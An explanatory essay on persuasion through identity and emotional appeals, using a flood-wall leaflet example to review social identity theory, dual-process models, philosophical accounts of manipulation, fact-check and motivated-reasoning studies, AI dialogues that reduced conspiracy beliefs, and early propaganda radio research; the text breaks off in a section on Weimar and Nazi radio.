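# Persuasion through group identity and emotion, and how it is measured in language models

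## What counts as persuasion through identity and emotion?

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as the process by which a message changes an audience's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. This definition covers both messages that offer reasons the audience could check and messages that appeal to people's identity, group belonging and fears. Campaigners, armies and advertisers have long relied on appeals to identity and emotion, and researchers now also look for them in computer-generated text.

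Aristotle sorted the means of persuasion into logos (reasoning), ethos (the speaker's character) and pathos (the audience's feelings). Group identity has no obvious place in that scheme. Gong and colleagues, who built a program that scores English text on 15 rhetorical dimensions, put "identity-based heuristics" under pathos, in a dimension they call propaganda. But an appeal such as "we are neighbours" can arguably be neither emotional nor propaganda, which is a reason to define identity appeals and emotional appeals separately.

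### Three leaflets about a flood wall

Suppose a town is about to vote on repairing its flood wall, and the campaign for a yes vote tries three leaflets.

- **Version A:** "The repair costs £2 million now and £5 million in ten years."
- **Version B:** "People in this town look after their own. Be one of us and vote yes."
- **Version C:** "If this fails, a child will drown."

Version A is an *argument*, meaning a message that offers reasons or evidence that readers could check and reject. It would still count as an argument if its reasons were bad. A voter could ask to see the engineers' quotations. She could also calculate that £2 million grows to £5 million in ten years at about 9.6 per cent a year, so a town that could reliably earn more than that might do better to wait, provided the wall holds in the meantime.

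Version B is an *identity appeal*, meaning that it uses a group the audience belongs to, or wants to belong to, as a reason to agree or act. It is also an *appeal to belonging*, which is an identity appeal based on an offer of inclusion in a group or relationship, or a threat of losing it. The offer in "be one of us and vote yes" is also an implied threat, since it suggests that people who vote no don't belong. "As parents, you will want this wall" is an identity appeal with no such offer or threat, because parents remain parents however they vote.

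Version C is an *emotional appeal* because it is meant to persuade by arousing a feeling such as fear, anger, guilt, pride or hope. It is also an argument, though a thin one, because it makes a prediction that an engineer could check by estimating how fast the water would rise and how many families sleep on the ground floor behind the wall. Version A is not an emotional appeal, even if £5 million alarms a taxpayer, because its figures are there for the reader to weigh.

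A single sentence can combine a factual claim with appeals to identity and emotion. "Our wall will not last five winters, and nobody who belongs here would let a neighbour's child drown" contains a forecast that an engineer could test, an address to a group, a threat of exclusion, and appeals to both fear and guilt. Anyone who counts appeals therefore has to allow several labels per sentence. Similarly, when an experiment compares an "emotional" leaflet with a "factual" one, both leaflets often mix facts and emotion.

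The leaflets also differ in what they could change. A *belief* is what a person takes to be true, for example that the wall is cracked. An *attitude* is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as the repair. Version A is meant to change attitudes to the repair by changing beliefs about its cost. Version B could win the vote without changing any beliefs about the wall.

Finding out which leaflet works best takes an experiment, and a language model could write all three. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it produces a reply by predicting one fragment after another. The *prompt* is the text it starts from, usually some standing instructions followed by whatever the user types. A researcher can get versions A and B from the same model by changing a line of the prompt, then show each version to a different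 random group of people.

The *persuasive effect* is the difference in average outcome between people who received a message and a control group who did not. If 52 per cent of the control group and 56 per cent of the leaflet's readers say they will vote yes, the effect is 4 percentage points (pp), or a relative rise of nearly 8 per cent. This is a net figure, so ten readers in a hundred could have moved to yes while six moved away. Larger groups make the estimate more precise. With 500 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the result) runs from about −2 to +10 pp, and with 5,000 in each group it runs from about 2 to 6. Many studies instead ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, where an effect of 4 means a difference of four points between the groups' averages.

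### Why "one of us" should move anybody

The American literary theorist Kenneth Burke thought that persuasion begins with common ground. Rodriguez recounts in *Persuasion, Identification & Framing* that Burke questioned the scholars who made logical argument the basis of persuasion. He held that a speaker persuades people only to the extent that he talks their language, in gesture, tone and image as well as in ideas, "identifying your ways with [theirs]". On this view, version A needs identification too, because voters may ignore sound figures from someone they see as an outsider with something to sell.

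In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Cialdini listed six principles of influence: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. Rodriguez places Burke's identification under liking, as similarity between speaker and audience. In *Pre-Suasion* (2016), Cialdini separated shared identity from liking by adding a seventh principle, *unity*, which holds that people say yes more readily to someone they count as one of their own. Liking can rest on resemblance, but unity needs a shared "we", such as the family you share with a cousin even if you have nothing else in common. Version B invokes unity, whereas "I fish in this river too" would invoke liking.

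A shared sense of "we" might also change how people respond to unwelcome evidence. *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias* (2026) proposes that partisans who feel at one with a source are less likely to see its climate message as an attack on themselves. This idea is related to *identity-protective cognition*, in which people judge evidence in a way that keeps them in good standing with their group.

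Henri Tajfel's experiments showed that it takes surprisingly little to create a "we". He described them in Scientific American's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970). He wanted to know whether discrimination requires a history of conflict. Banyard and Grayson, in *Experiments in intergroup discrimination (Tajfel 1970)*, describe how he divided boys into groups, supposedly by whether they preferred the paintings of Paul Klee or another artist, but actually at random.

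*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes the *minimal group* experiment, in which each subject worked alone through a booklet, awarding money to pairs of other subjects but never to himself. He knew the recipients only by code number and group, such as member 51 of group X and member 33 of group Y. The groups had never met, had no existing conflict and had nothing to gain from each other. Subjects still favoured their own group (the *in-group*) over the other group (the *out-group*).

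Fairness also influenced the awards. But when subjects favoured their own group, they cared more about the gap between the groups than about their own group's total. To use invented figures, they would tend to choose £11 for their own group and £8 for the other over £15 for their own and £17 for the other. Favouritism persisted when the experimenters told subjects that they had formed the groups at random. In a later study by Turner, people kept relatively less for themselves when sharing with an anonymous member of their own group than when sharing with an outsider.

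Critics, among them Gerard and Hoyt, replied that the subjects were doing what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner answered that few subjects had any idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that those few did not always conform to it. They also asked why a mere hint about groups should produce competition so much more easily than fair sharing or a joint effort to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. This second point does not fully settle the criticism, because it allows that the hint may have caused the competition. That possibility matters little for the study of persuasion, since a campaign leaflet is also a hint about which groups matter.

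Tajfel and Turner built *social identity theory* on these results. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want to think well of their groups, which they judge by comparing them with others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes the favouritism to a change in how the subjects saw themselves, as they came to think of themselves as group members as well as individuals.

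Tajfel and Turner's account applies only when members see the group as part of who they are and the situation offers a comparison that matters with a group that seems relevant. Being labeled a member by outsiders is not enough. Version B should therefore have little effect on a commuter who moved in last year and thinks of the town as a place to sleep. A line about the rival town upstream, which has already repaired its wall, might have more effect on lifelong residents. Both predictions are inferences, because subjects in the minimal-group studies divided money and the studies did not test persuasion.

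### How much the reader thinks

Theories of persuasion start from how much thought a reader gives a message. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes. On the *central route*, a person considers the merits of the information. On the *peripheral route*, a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker, changes the person's attitude without that scrutiny. Petty and Cacioppo call careful thought about the issue "elaboration", which ranges from none to a full assessment of every argument.

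How carefully a voter weighs the arguments depends on motivation (whether their street might flood) and ability (whether they have the time and can follow an engineer's report). As either falls, cues have more influence. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, attitudes formed through the central route, by weighing arguments, last longer, resist counter-persuasion better and predict behaviour better than attitudes based on cues.

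Under the model's third postulate, any feature of a message or its setting can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much and in what direction people think. Researchers therefore can't classify version A as "central" and versions B and C as "peripheral" from the text alone. Someone skimming version B on a bus may take "one of us" as a cue that people like them support this. A voter who thinks hard about floods may treat the town's habit of mutual help as an argument, because she will need her neighbours if the town floods. The same words may lead a third reader to study the rest of the leaflet more closely, or more indulgently. Because the model is this flexible, researchers can fit almost any result to it after the fact unless they measure elaboration separately.

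Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* is closely related. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, contrasts systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, with heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule of thumb such as "people generally agree with people they like". Another such rule is that a message is probably wrong if the rest of the audience rejects it. These rules take less effort but are less reliable, so people should tend to use them when little depends on being right. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) add that systematic processing is unlikely unless a person is both able and motivated to do it, while heuristic processing can happen without either.

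Chaiken tested this on 207 undergraduates. They read an interview in which a university administrator argued that people should sleep much less than eight hours, or that the university should adopt a trimester system. He gave either six arguments or two, and he either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, so their opinion would have consequences, while others expected to discuss a different topic. Students who expected to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more when they read six arguments, and the administrator's likability made no difference. The other students changed their opinions more when he was likable, regardless of the number of arguments. When Chaiken's team telephoned the students about ten days later, opinion change based on the arguments had lasted better.

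Her second experiment set likability against the number of arguments by giving students either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Uninvolved students clearly preferred the likable speaker, while involved students only slightly favoured the five arguments. In the first experiment, the unlikable speaker was an administrator who called undergraduates irresponsible in front of an undergraduate audience. This made him disagreeable but also placed him outside their group, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dislike from the effect of group identity.

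Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenged both models by arguing for a single route. They held that cues and arguments are both evidence from which a person draws a conclusion, and that the two seemed to work differently in experiments largely because the cues were short and simple while the arguments were long. The flood wall example fits this account fairly well, because "She lives behind the wall too" is both a fact about group membership and evidence that the speaker will bear the consequences of bad advice.

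### When feeling and membership are reasons

Fear is an appropriate response to a real danger, and a voter who feels nothing on learning that the wall may collapse has probably missed something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reports a standard from the philosopher Robert Noggle for judging such responses. A belief falls short of the ideal when it is false, attention falls short when it dwells on what matters less to the choice, and an emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation. The fear in version C is fitting if homes with children stand behind the wall, and misplaced if the wall protects a car park. If a death is possible but very unlikely, "will drown" arouses more fear than the danger warrants.

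Membership works similarly. "You live here" can be a good reason to vote yes, because a flood strikes the whole town, residents will share the bill, and many people think they owe their neighbours something they do not owe strangers. "Be one of us" is a weaker reason unless the neighbours would punish a no vote, because someone who votes no still lives in the town.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

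Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He might make her feel guilty, convince her that her friends will reject her, or threaten to withdraw his friendship. Most people would call all of these tactics manipulation, but each proposed criterion has trouble accounting for some of them.

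One test is whether the influence *bypasses reason*. If that means avoiding deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, none of Irving's tactics qualifies, because Tonya thinks about every one of them. If it means any non-rational influence, the test includes far too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule, and dressing well for an interview. Counting some emotional appeals as rational avoids that result, but leaves the original problem of deciding which ones.

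Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Other writers require the aim to be hidden instead. Both definitions cover Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not peer pressure or a teenager nagging for a phone, where the influence and its purpose are obvious.

Joel Rudinow's test for manipulation was whether the influence involves deception or *plays on a supposed weakness* of the target. It covers more cases, but only by combining two dissimilar things. Accounts that treat manipulation as *trickery*, the attempt to induce a faulty belief, desire or emotion, rely on a single idea but cover fewer cases. They account for Iago's behavior well but have difficulty with emotional blackmail. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it also fails.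 Other writers treat manipulation as *pressure* short of coercion, though most of them claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

Applied to the leaflets, the tests come apart.

| Test | Version B ("Be one of us") | Version C ("a child will drown") |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not on a strict reading: the voter must see herself as a townsperson and draw the conclusion | Not on a strict reading: she must connect the wall, the water and the child |
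| Hidden influence or aim | No, since it names the vote it wants; yes if the writer conceals a stake in the building contract | The same |
| Trickery | Yes if the writer knows that nobody's place in the town depends on the vote | Yes if the writer knows that the risk is slight |
| Pressure, or playing on a weakness | Yes if a no vote costs people their standing, above all for a lonely newcomer | Perhaps, if the campaign sends it to bereaved parents |

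Most of these verdicts depend on facts outside the leaflet, such as what the writer knew, who received it, and what happens to people who refuse. Version A could mislead too, since a writer can choose which true figures to print. Counting the identity or emotional appeals in a body of text therefore doesn't measure how much manipulation it contains, even if every label is correct.

Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to name the feature that prompted a complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Lawmakers and AI companies need rules they can apply, so they have written their own.

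## Why can such persuasion survive a factual rebuttal?

Suppose a week before the vote, the town's engineer publishes a survey showing that the flood wall is sound. Version C, which warned of a drowned child, loses most of its force with anyone who trusts the engineer. Version B ("be one of us and vote yes") loses none, because it made no claim about the wall. Even a voter who accepts the survey could still favour the repair, either because she goes along with whichever side her neighbours take or because she realises she would lose friends by agreeing with the engineer in public. These obstacles to a rebuttal are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

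### Appeals with nothing to check

Most campaign talk falls somewhere between version B and a plain assertion. Donald Trump's speech accepting the 2016 Republican nomination described an "epidemic" of violent crime but did not directly state that crime had risen. The Associated Press responded with FBI figures showing that violent crime fell from 758 crimes per 100,000 people in 1991 to 366 in 2014. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues point out in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* that fact-checkers often respond this way, addressing an inference that listeners might draw rather than the literal statement.

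In a debate that autumn, Trump spoke of thousands of jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. The New York Times agreed that both states had lost many manufacturing jobs over a generation, but added that in the past year Ohio had gained 78,300 jobs and Michigan 75,800. These gains did not disprove his claim, because thousands of jobs can leave a state while more arrive. A listener who took the line to mean "people like us have been abandoned" could accept all of these figures and still feel aggrieved.

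The case for this obstacle is mostly logical, since a rebuttal needs a claim to rebut. The nearest experimental evidence concerns the *continued influence effect*, the tendency to keep relying on misinformation after a correction. According to *Would I lie to you?*, a study of political misinformation in Britain, corrections lower belief in a false claim, but usually not to the level of people who never saw it. People also often rely on the claim more when answering questions that require an inference than when asked about it directly. An impression can apparently persist after the claim that created it has been corrected. Group loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears with non-political misinformation.

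A factual rebuttal can't answer an appeal that implies no checkable claim. One alternative is to warn people about the tactic in advance, which psychologists call inoculation.

### Corrected beliefs, unchanged attitudes

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether fact-checks of Trump changed what his supporters believed and what they thought of him. For their first experiment they surveyed 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in September 2016. A control group read about birdwatching. Everyone else read a news article about Trump's crime claims, in one of four versions:

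- the claims alone
- the claims and a fact-check citing federal statistics
- the same, plus a statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the statistics
- the same, plus Manafort's suggestion that nobody should trust the FBI

On a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a bigger perceived rise in crime, Trump supporters in the Morning Consult sample averaged 4.17 without a fact-check and 3.31 with one. Adding Manafort's denial raised the average to 3.62, and adding his attack on the FBI raised it only slightly more, to 3.65. So Trump supporters changed their beliefs substantially in response to a fact that embarrassed their candidate, even when his campaign told them to ignore it. They did so even though they rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check.

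The supporters' opinion of Trump barely changed. Those who saw the fact-check rated him lower than those who read the claims alone, by 0.10 points in one sample and 0.21 in the other, on a five-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the larger one is compatible with anything from no change to a fall of nearly half a point. The study therefore found no measurable effect, but it did not rule out a small one.

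The second experiment addressed the concern that people had already heard the crime fact-check weeks earlier. The researchers recruited 1,546 people, asked them to watch the first presidential debate, and surveyed them immediately afterward. A random half of those who responded saw a correction of the jobs claim. The correction reduced misperceptions about unemployment by 0.54 points among Trump supporters and 0.34 among Clinton supporters. Five days later, Trump's supporters were a little less likely to think he had won the debate, but their voting intentions had not changed.

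*Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) reports much the same result from a year earlier in the campaign, when Trump was one of 14 Republican candidates. The 1,776 participants rated four false statements Trump had made, such as that vaccines cause autism, and four true ones. Half saw the statements under his name, and the rest saw them with no source. Everyone then read a short explanation of why each statement was true or false, and rated the statements again either immediately or a week later.

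PsyPost's *Study shows information sources affect voters* reports that, before the explanations, Republicans' average belief in the false statements was about 6 out of 10 with Trump's name attached and about 4.5 without it. After the explanations, belief in the false statements fell sharply in both parties, then partly recovered over the week. Trump's Republican supporters did not change their voting intentions to match, and those who revised their beliefs most did not turn against him more than the others did.

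The study's design may have protected Trump, because participants learned that he was right four times as well as wrong four times. Eight false statements might have hurt him more.

In a second experiment, with 960 people, Swire and colleagues attributed the explanations to Democrats, to Republicans or to a non-partisan fact-checking website. The label made relatively little difference, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that people listen to corrections only from their own side.

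It need not be irrational to accept a correction and keep the same attitude. Someone who backs a candidate for his position on immigration has little reason to switch because the candidate misstated an unemployment figure, and someone who already thinks all politicians exaggerate learns nothing new from another exaggeration. In the flood wall example, a voter might accept the engineer's survey and still want the repair because it would employ her brother.

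### When the party's position outweighs the policy

People can also let group loyalty, rather than the facts, settle a question before they hear any rebuttal. Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), gave American students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. The generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and included full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The stringent version paid $250, offered partial insurance and cut people off for life after 18 months. Both were more extreme than any real programme at the time. Some students read that 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans in the House of Representatives backed the plan, and others read the reverse.

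He had picked strong partisans, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives. These are their average ratings, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour):

| Policy and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

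Liberals liked a harsh policy when Democrats backed it, and conservatives liked a lavish one when Republicans did. The policy's content still had some influence, but in an unexpected direction. Both groups tended to rate a policy higher when its supporters seemed to be going against their usual position.

Without party labels, students judged the policy on its merits. In a second study, which tested 54 liberals, those who saw no labels rated the generous plan above the stringent one (4.75 against 3.31). The preference reversed when the stringent plan was labeled Democratic and the generous plan Republican (5.00 for the stringent plan, 3.20 for the generous one). How much the students said they knew about welfare made no difference.

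In Cohen's third study, 31 conservatives saw both plans side by side. Those who saw party labels reported reading just as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details (9.82 against 10.14), so careless reading probably doesn't explain the labels' effect. A fourth study suggested that the party's endorsement changed the factual qualities students assumed the policy had and the moral values they saw in it. If so, people who hear a rebuttal about the policy's costs have already decided what sort of policy it is.

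The students did not think they had been influenced in this way. In the first study, they rated the proposal's details (5.71 out of 7) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) as the main sources of their opinion, and rated the views of the typical Democrat or Republican much lower (3.25).

Cohen's experiments used small samples of committed partisans at a university, judging an unfamiliar policy, and nobody tried to correct them. Cohen expected weaker effects on issues such as abortion, where people already know what each position means. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about the policy weakened their party's influence, while getting them to think harder did not. This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's strongest claim, that the policy's content had no effect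 once students knew their party's view. It also suggests that facts can offset some of a party label's influence if people receive them. Settling how party cues compare with arguments requires larger experiments than Cohen's.

### What it costs to agree with the evidence

Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition starts from an individual's incentives. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) argues that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate. Being wrong about the science does her no harm, but if she disagrees with the people around her, she may lose their trust, her standing in the community and perhaps work. It can therefore make sense for each person to read evidence in a way that suits their group, even though everyone is worse off when a whole society does so.

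Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts ever become badges of group membership. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example. But where a fact has become a badge, the theory makes the surprising prediction that people who are good with numbers should be more divided than everyone else, because they are better able to defend their side, an effect called *motivated numeracy*.

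Researchers gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented experimental results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The correct answer is that the cream does harm, because about 75 per cent of users improved compared with about 84 per cent of non-users. A quick reading suggests that it works, because 223 is much bigger than 75 or 107. Other participants saw the same numbers as a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings, so the correct answer was that crime fell under the ban in some versions and rose in others.

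59 per cent of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, three quarters of the most numerate tenth got it right, whatever their politics, but in the gun version only 57 per cent did. According to the team's statistical model, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it suited the other side. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

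Kahan and colleagues think that people stopped at the quick answer when they liked it and looked harder when they didn't, and that only the numerate ones then found the mistake. Numerate people were more divided than less numerate people by 20 points, give or take 16, so even on the original data the extra division could have been as small as 4 points.

### A model of loyalty and accuracy

The incentive behind Kahan's theory can be written as a small model. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated them.

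A townswoman has to say in front of her neighbours whether the wall is failing. Let p be the probability she privately gives to that claim, a the value she places on being right, and b the value of showing loyalty to neighbours who all say it is failing. Affirming the claim pays a·p + b. Denying it pays a·(1 − p). She affirms when

a·p + b > a·(1 − p), which rearranges to p > (a − b) / (2a).

If loyalty is worth nothing (b = 0), the threshold is 0.5, and she says whatever she thinks is more likely. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.25. Suppose the engineer's survey then lowers p from 0.7 to 0.3, so that she now thinks the wall is probably sound. Because 0.3 is still above 0.25, she keeps saying that the wall is failing, and anyone listening would conclude that the survey had no effect.

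The survey did have an effect. Before it, affirming was worth 1.2 to her and denying 0.3. Afterwards, affirming was worth 0.8 and denying 0.7. A second piece of evidence that lowered p to 0.2 would change what she says. A larger penalty for being wrong would also change it. With a = 2, the threshold rises to 0.375, so at p = 0.3 she would side with the engineer. But if b is as large as a, the threshold falls to zero and no amount of evidence will change her public answer.

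Some evidence supports this split between what people think and what they say. Nyhan and colleagues cite work by Khanna and Sood, who found that people answered correctly more often when paid to do so, although they thought the study less fair. Payment raises a, but it may also lead people to guess which answer the researchers want, so the result is suggestive at best.

In the model, loyalty affects only what the woman says, and p is an honest estimate. Kahan thinks loyalty also affects p, because it steers how people read the evidence. This distinction matters for interpreting surveys. Neighbours don't see the answers to an anonymous online questionnaire, so b should be close to zero, and corrections may look more effective there than they would at a town meeting.

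### Do corrections backfire?

For some years the best-known finding about corrections was that they could strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this *backfire effect* in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, with or without a correction. After reading a correction, conservatives became more likely to believe the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. The same happened with a claim that tax cuts had raised government revenue. The experiments were small, with 130 students in one and 197 in the other, and corrections backfired in two of the five tests.

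Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2018). They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no case of it. On about 80 per cent of the issues, though, how far corrections moved people varied with their ideology.

Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on the Trump fact-check experiments, which were designed to make backfire as likely as possible. They took place during a presidential campaign and involved a polarising candidate and a party official attacking the correction. The researchers found no backfire, and neither did Swire and colleagues. Backfire may still happen occasionally, but there is no longer reason to expect that correcting people will entrench their mistakes.

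### Are numerate people more biased?

Several studies have also failed to replicate motivated numeracy. An early failure, by Ballarini and Sloman, led to an argument about whether their study was a fair test, including a critical guest post on Kahan's own project blog, Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017). *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four research teams that did not find the effect between 2020 and 2022, and describes the science as "hardly settled".

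*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports what is probably the best test. The researchers drew a nationally representative sample at random from the population, instead of taking volunteers, and covered five contentious issues. More numerate people read the table more accurately whether or not they liked the result, which contradicts the claim that people use numerical skill to defend their group's views. But people of all abilities were still more accurate when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for participants' prior beliefs.

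In a study of 1,000 adults, Yu and Opfer (2024), *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their existing attitude to the issue, but not when they sorted them by political identity. People were also 75 per cent more accurate when the data came on number lines instead of in a table. Some of the apparent bias in these experiments may therefore come from confusing tables.

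The claim that people read evidence somewhat more favourably when it suits their side has held up better than the claim that clever people do this the most.

### Bias, or different starting points?

Even the narrower claim has a rival explanation. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the usual experiments cannot separate a motive to protect one's group from ordinary reasoning that starts from different beliefs. Democrats and Republicans, for example, differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already think is true.

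Two voters can read the engineer's survey, trust it equally, and still disagree about whether the wall is probably failing. Suppose both think the survey's result is four times as likely if the wall is sound as if it is failing. One started out 90 per cent sure that the wall was failing, which is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, divides those odds by four, so she ends up 69 per cent sure. The other started at 30 per cent and ends at about 10. Each has moved by about 20 points and neither has made a mistake, but a reporter who interviewed them only afterwards might well conclude from their disagreement that facts don't change people's minds.

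People may also differ in how much they trust the source of a rebuttal. If someone has good reason to think the wall is failing, a survey that finds it sound gives them some evidence that the surveyor is careless. Trump supporters who gave the article containing the fact-check lower ratings may have been protecting their identity or making a similar inference, and we can't determine which from the ratings alone.

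Stagnaro and colleagues found that the advantage for agreeable results remained after they controlled for prior beliefs, which suggests that prior beliefs don't explain all of it. But survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so unmeasured differences in prior beliefs could still explain some of the remaining advantage.

The starting beliefs may also come from the group. A lifelong resident may be 90 per cent sure about the wall only because everyone she knows has said so for years. She can then reason faultlessly about the survey and still reach a conclusion that the group determined.

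### Conversations that changed conspiracy beliefs

If identity made people immune to evidence, conspiracy theorists should be among the hardest people to persuade. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. Participants then had a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model instructed to argue against each person's theory using that person's own reasons. A control group instead chatted with the model about something unrelated.

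Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. It also occurred among people who said the theory was important to their identity. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

Follow-up studies examined whether people were persuaded simply because they saw the machine as neutral or liked its politeness. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions to see which part of the conversation mattered. The effect held up under most of the changes but largely disappeared when the model had to persuade people without using facts and evidence. *Information density*, the number of checkable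 claims in a conversation, is therefore an obvious thing to measure in other kinds of persuasion by chatbots.

The fall of 20 per cent is an average, and most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. The conversations were also private. In terms of the model above, they lowered p in a setting where b was small. They do not show what a believer would later say to friends who share the theory, but they do show that a belief can matter to someone's identity and still weaken in response to evidence, if the evidence answers that person's own reasons for holding it.

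### How far "facts do not work" is true

Where beliefs are concerned, such persuasion mostly does not survive a factual rebuttal. People in every camp become more accurate when they see a correction, even on charged subjects. In nationally representative surveys from around the 2020 and 2022 American elections, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that randomly assigned fact-checks changed even Trump supporters' views about election fraud claims. How long a correction lasts is less certain. The effect of the two or three sentences that Swire and colleagues used had partly worn off after a week, while the effect of Costello's tailored conversations held for two months. The studies differ in too many ways to say whether length, tailoring or the subject made the difference.

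The slogan is closer to the truth as a statement about candidates and votes, at least for one or a few corrections during a presidential campaign. These experiments did not test the effect of years of corrections. The slogan is most accurate for an appeal like version B, but it is still a little unfair to the engineer, because her survey could convince the whole town that the wall is sound and still not answer a leaflet that never mentioned the wall's condition.

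## What have campaigns built on group identity and fear achieved?

In the experiments on fact-checks and party labels, researchers decided who read what. Real campaigns mostly reach people who choose to listen, and a radio station's listeners may have shared its views before it went on air. To find out what a campaign changed, researchers have looked for cases where chance kept some people from hearing a broadcast that their neighbours heard, such as when a hill blocked the signal.

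### Seven devices and a radio priest

In 1937 Clyde Miller, a former journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis to help Americans recognise propaganda. That November its bulletin listed seven devices:

- name-calling, or giving an idea a bad label so that people reject it without looking at the evidence
- glittering generality, or attaching a virtuous word such as "freedom" so that people accept it just as quickly
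- transfer, or borrowing the prestige of something the audience reveres, such as a flag or a church
- testimonial, or having a respected (or hated) person speak for or against something
- plain folks, in which a speaker presents himself as an ordinary person like his audience
- card stacking, or choosing facts and falsehoods to make the best or worst case
- bandwagon, or telling people that everyone in their group is already on board

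Plain folks, transfer and bandwagon depend most on group identity. The Institute used "bandwagon" to mean an appeal to people who share a tie such as nationality, religion, race or occupation, which is narrower than a general appeal to numbers. Card stacking relies on apparent evidence, which a fact-checker can check.

The Institute's 1939 book *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, edited by Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee, applied its list of seven devices to Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest whose radio programme mixed attacks on bankers with antisemitism. The editors marked each device with a symbol in the text of his speeches. Readers could see which devices Coughlin used, but not whether they worked. They also could not judge from the symbols whether he was wrong, because someone arguing for a good cause could use all seven devices too. The Institute closed in 1942, after the United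 States entered the war.

The economist Tianyi Wang estimated Coughlin's effect on the 1936 presidential election in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021). Coughlin had turned against President Roosevelt before the election. Wang compared counties where the terrain let Coughlin's radio signal through with counties where it did not. This is a *natural experiment*, in which chance roughly substitutes for random assignment. One standard deviation more exposure (a typical difference between counties) cut Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points, in an election he won by more than 20 points.

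The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics. This may be because Catholic listeners responded to a priest as one of their own, or because they tuned in more often. Signal strength cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Radio under Weimar and under Hitler

Germany is a harder test because control of its radio network passed to the Nazis midway through their rise. The Weimar government ran the news and largely kept the Nazis off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and controlled broadcasting for the election of 5 March.

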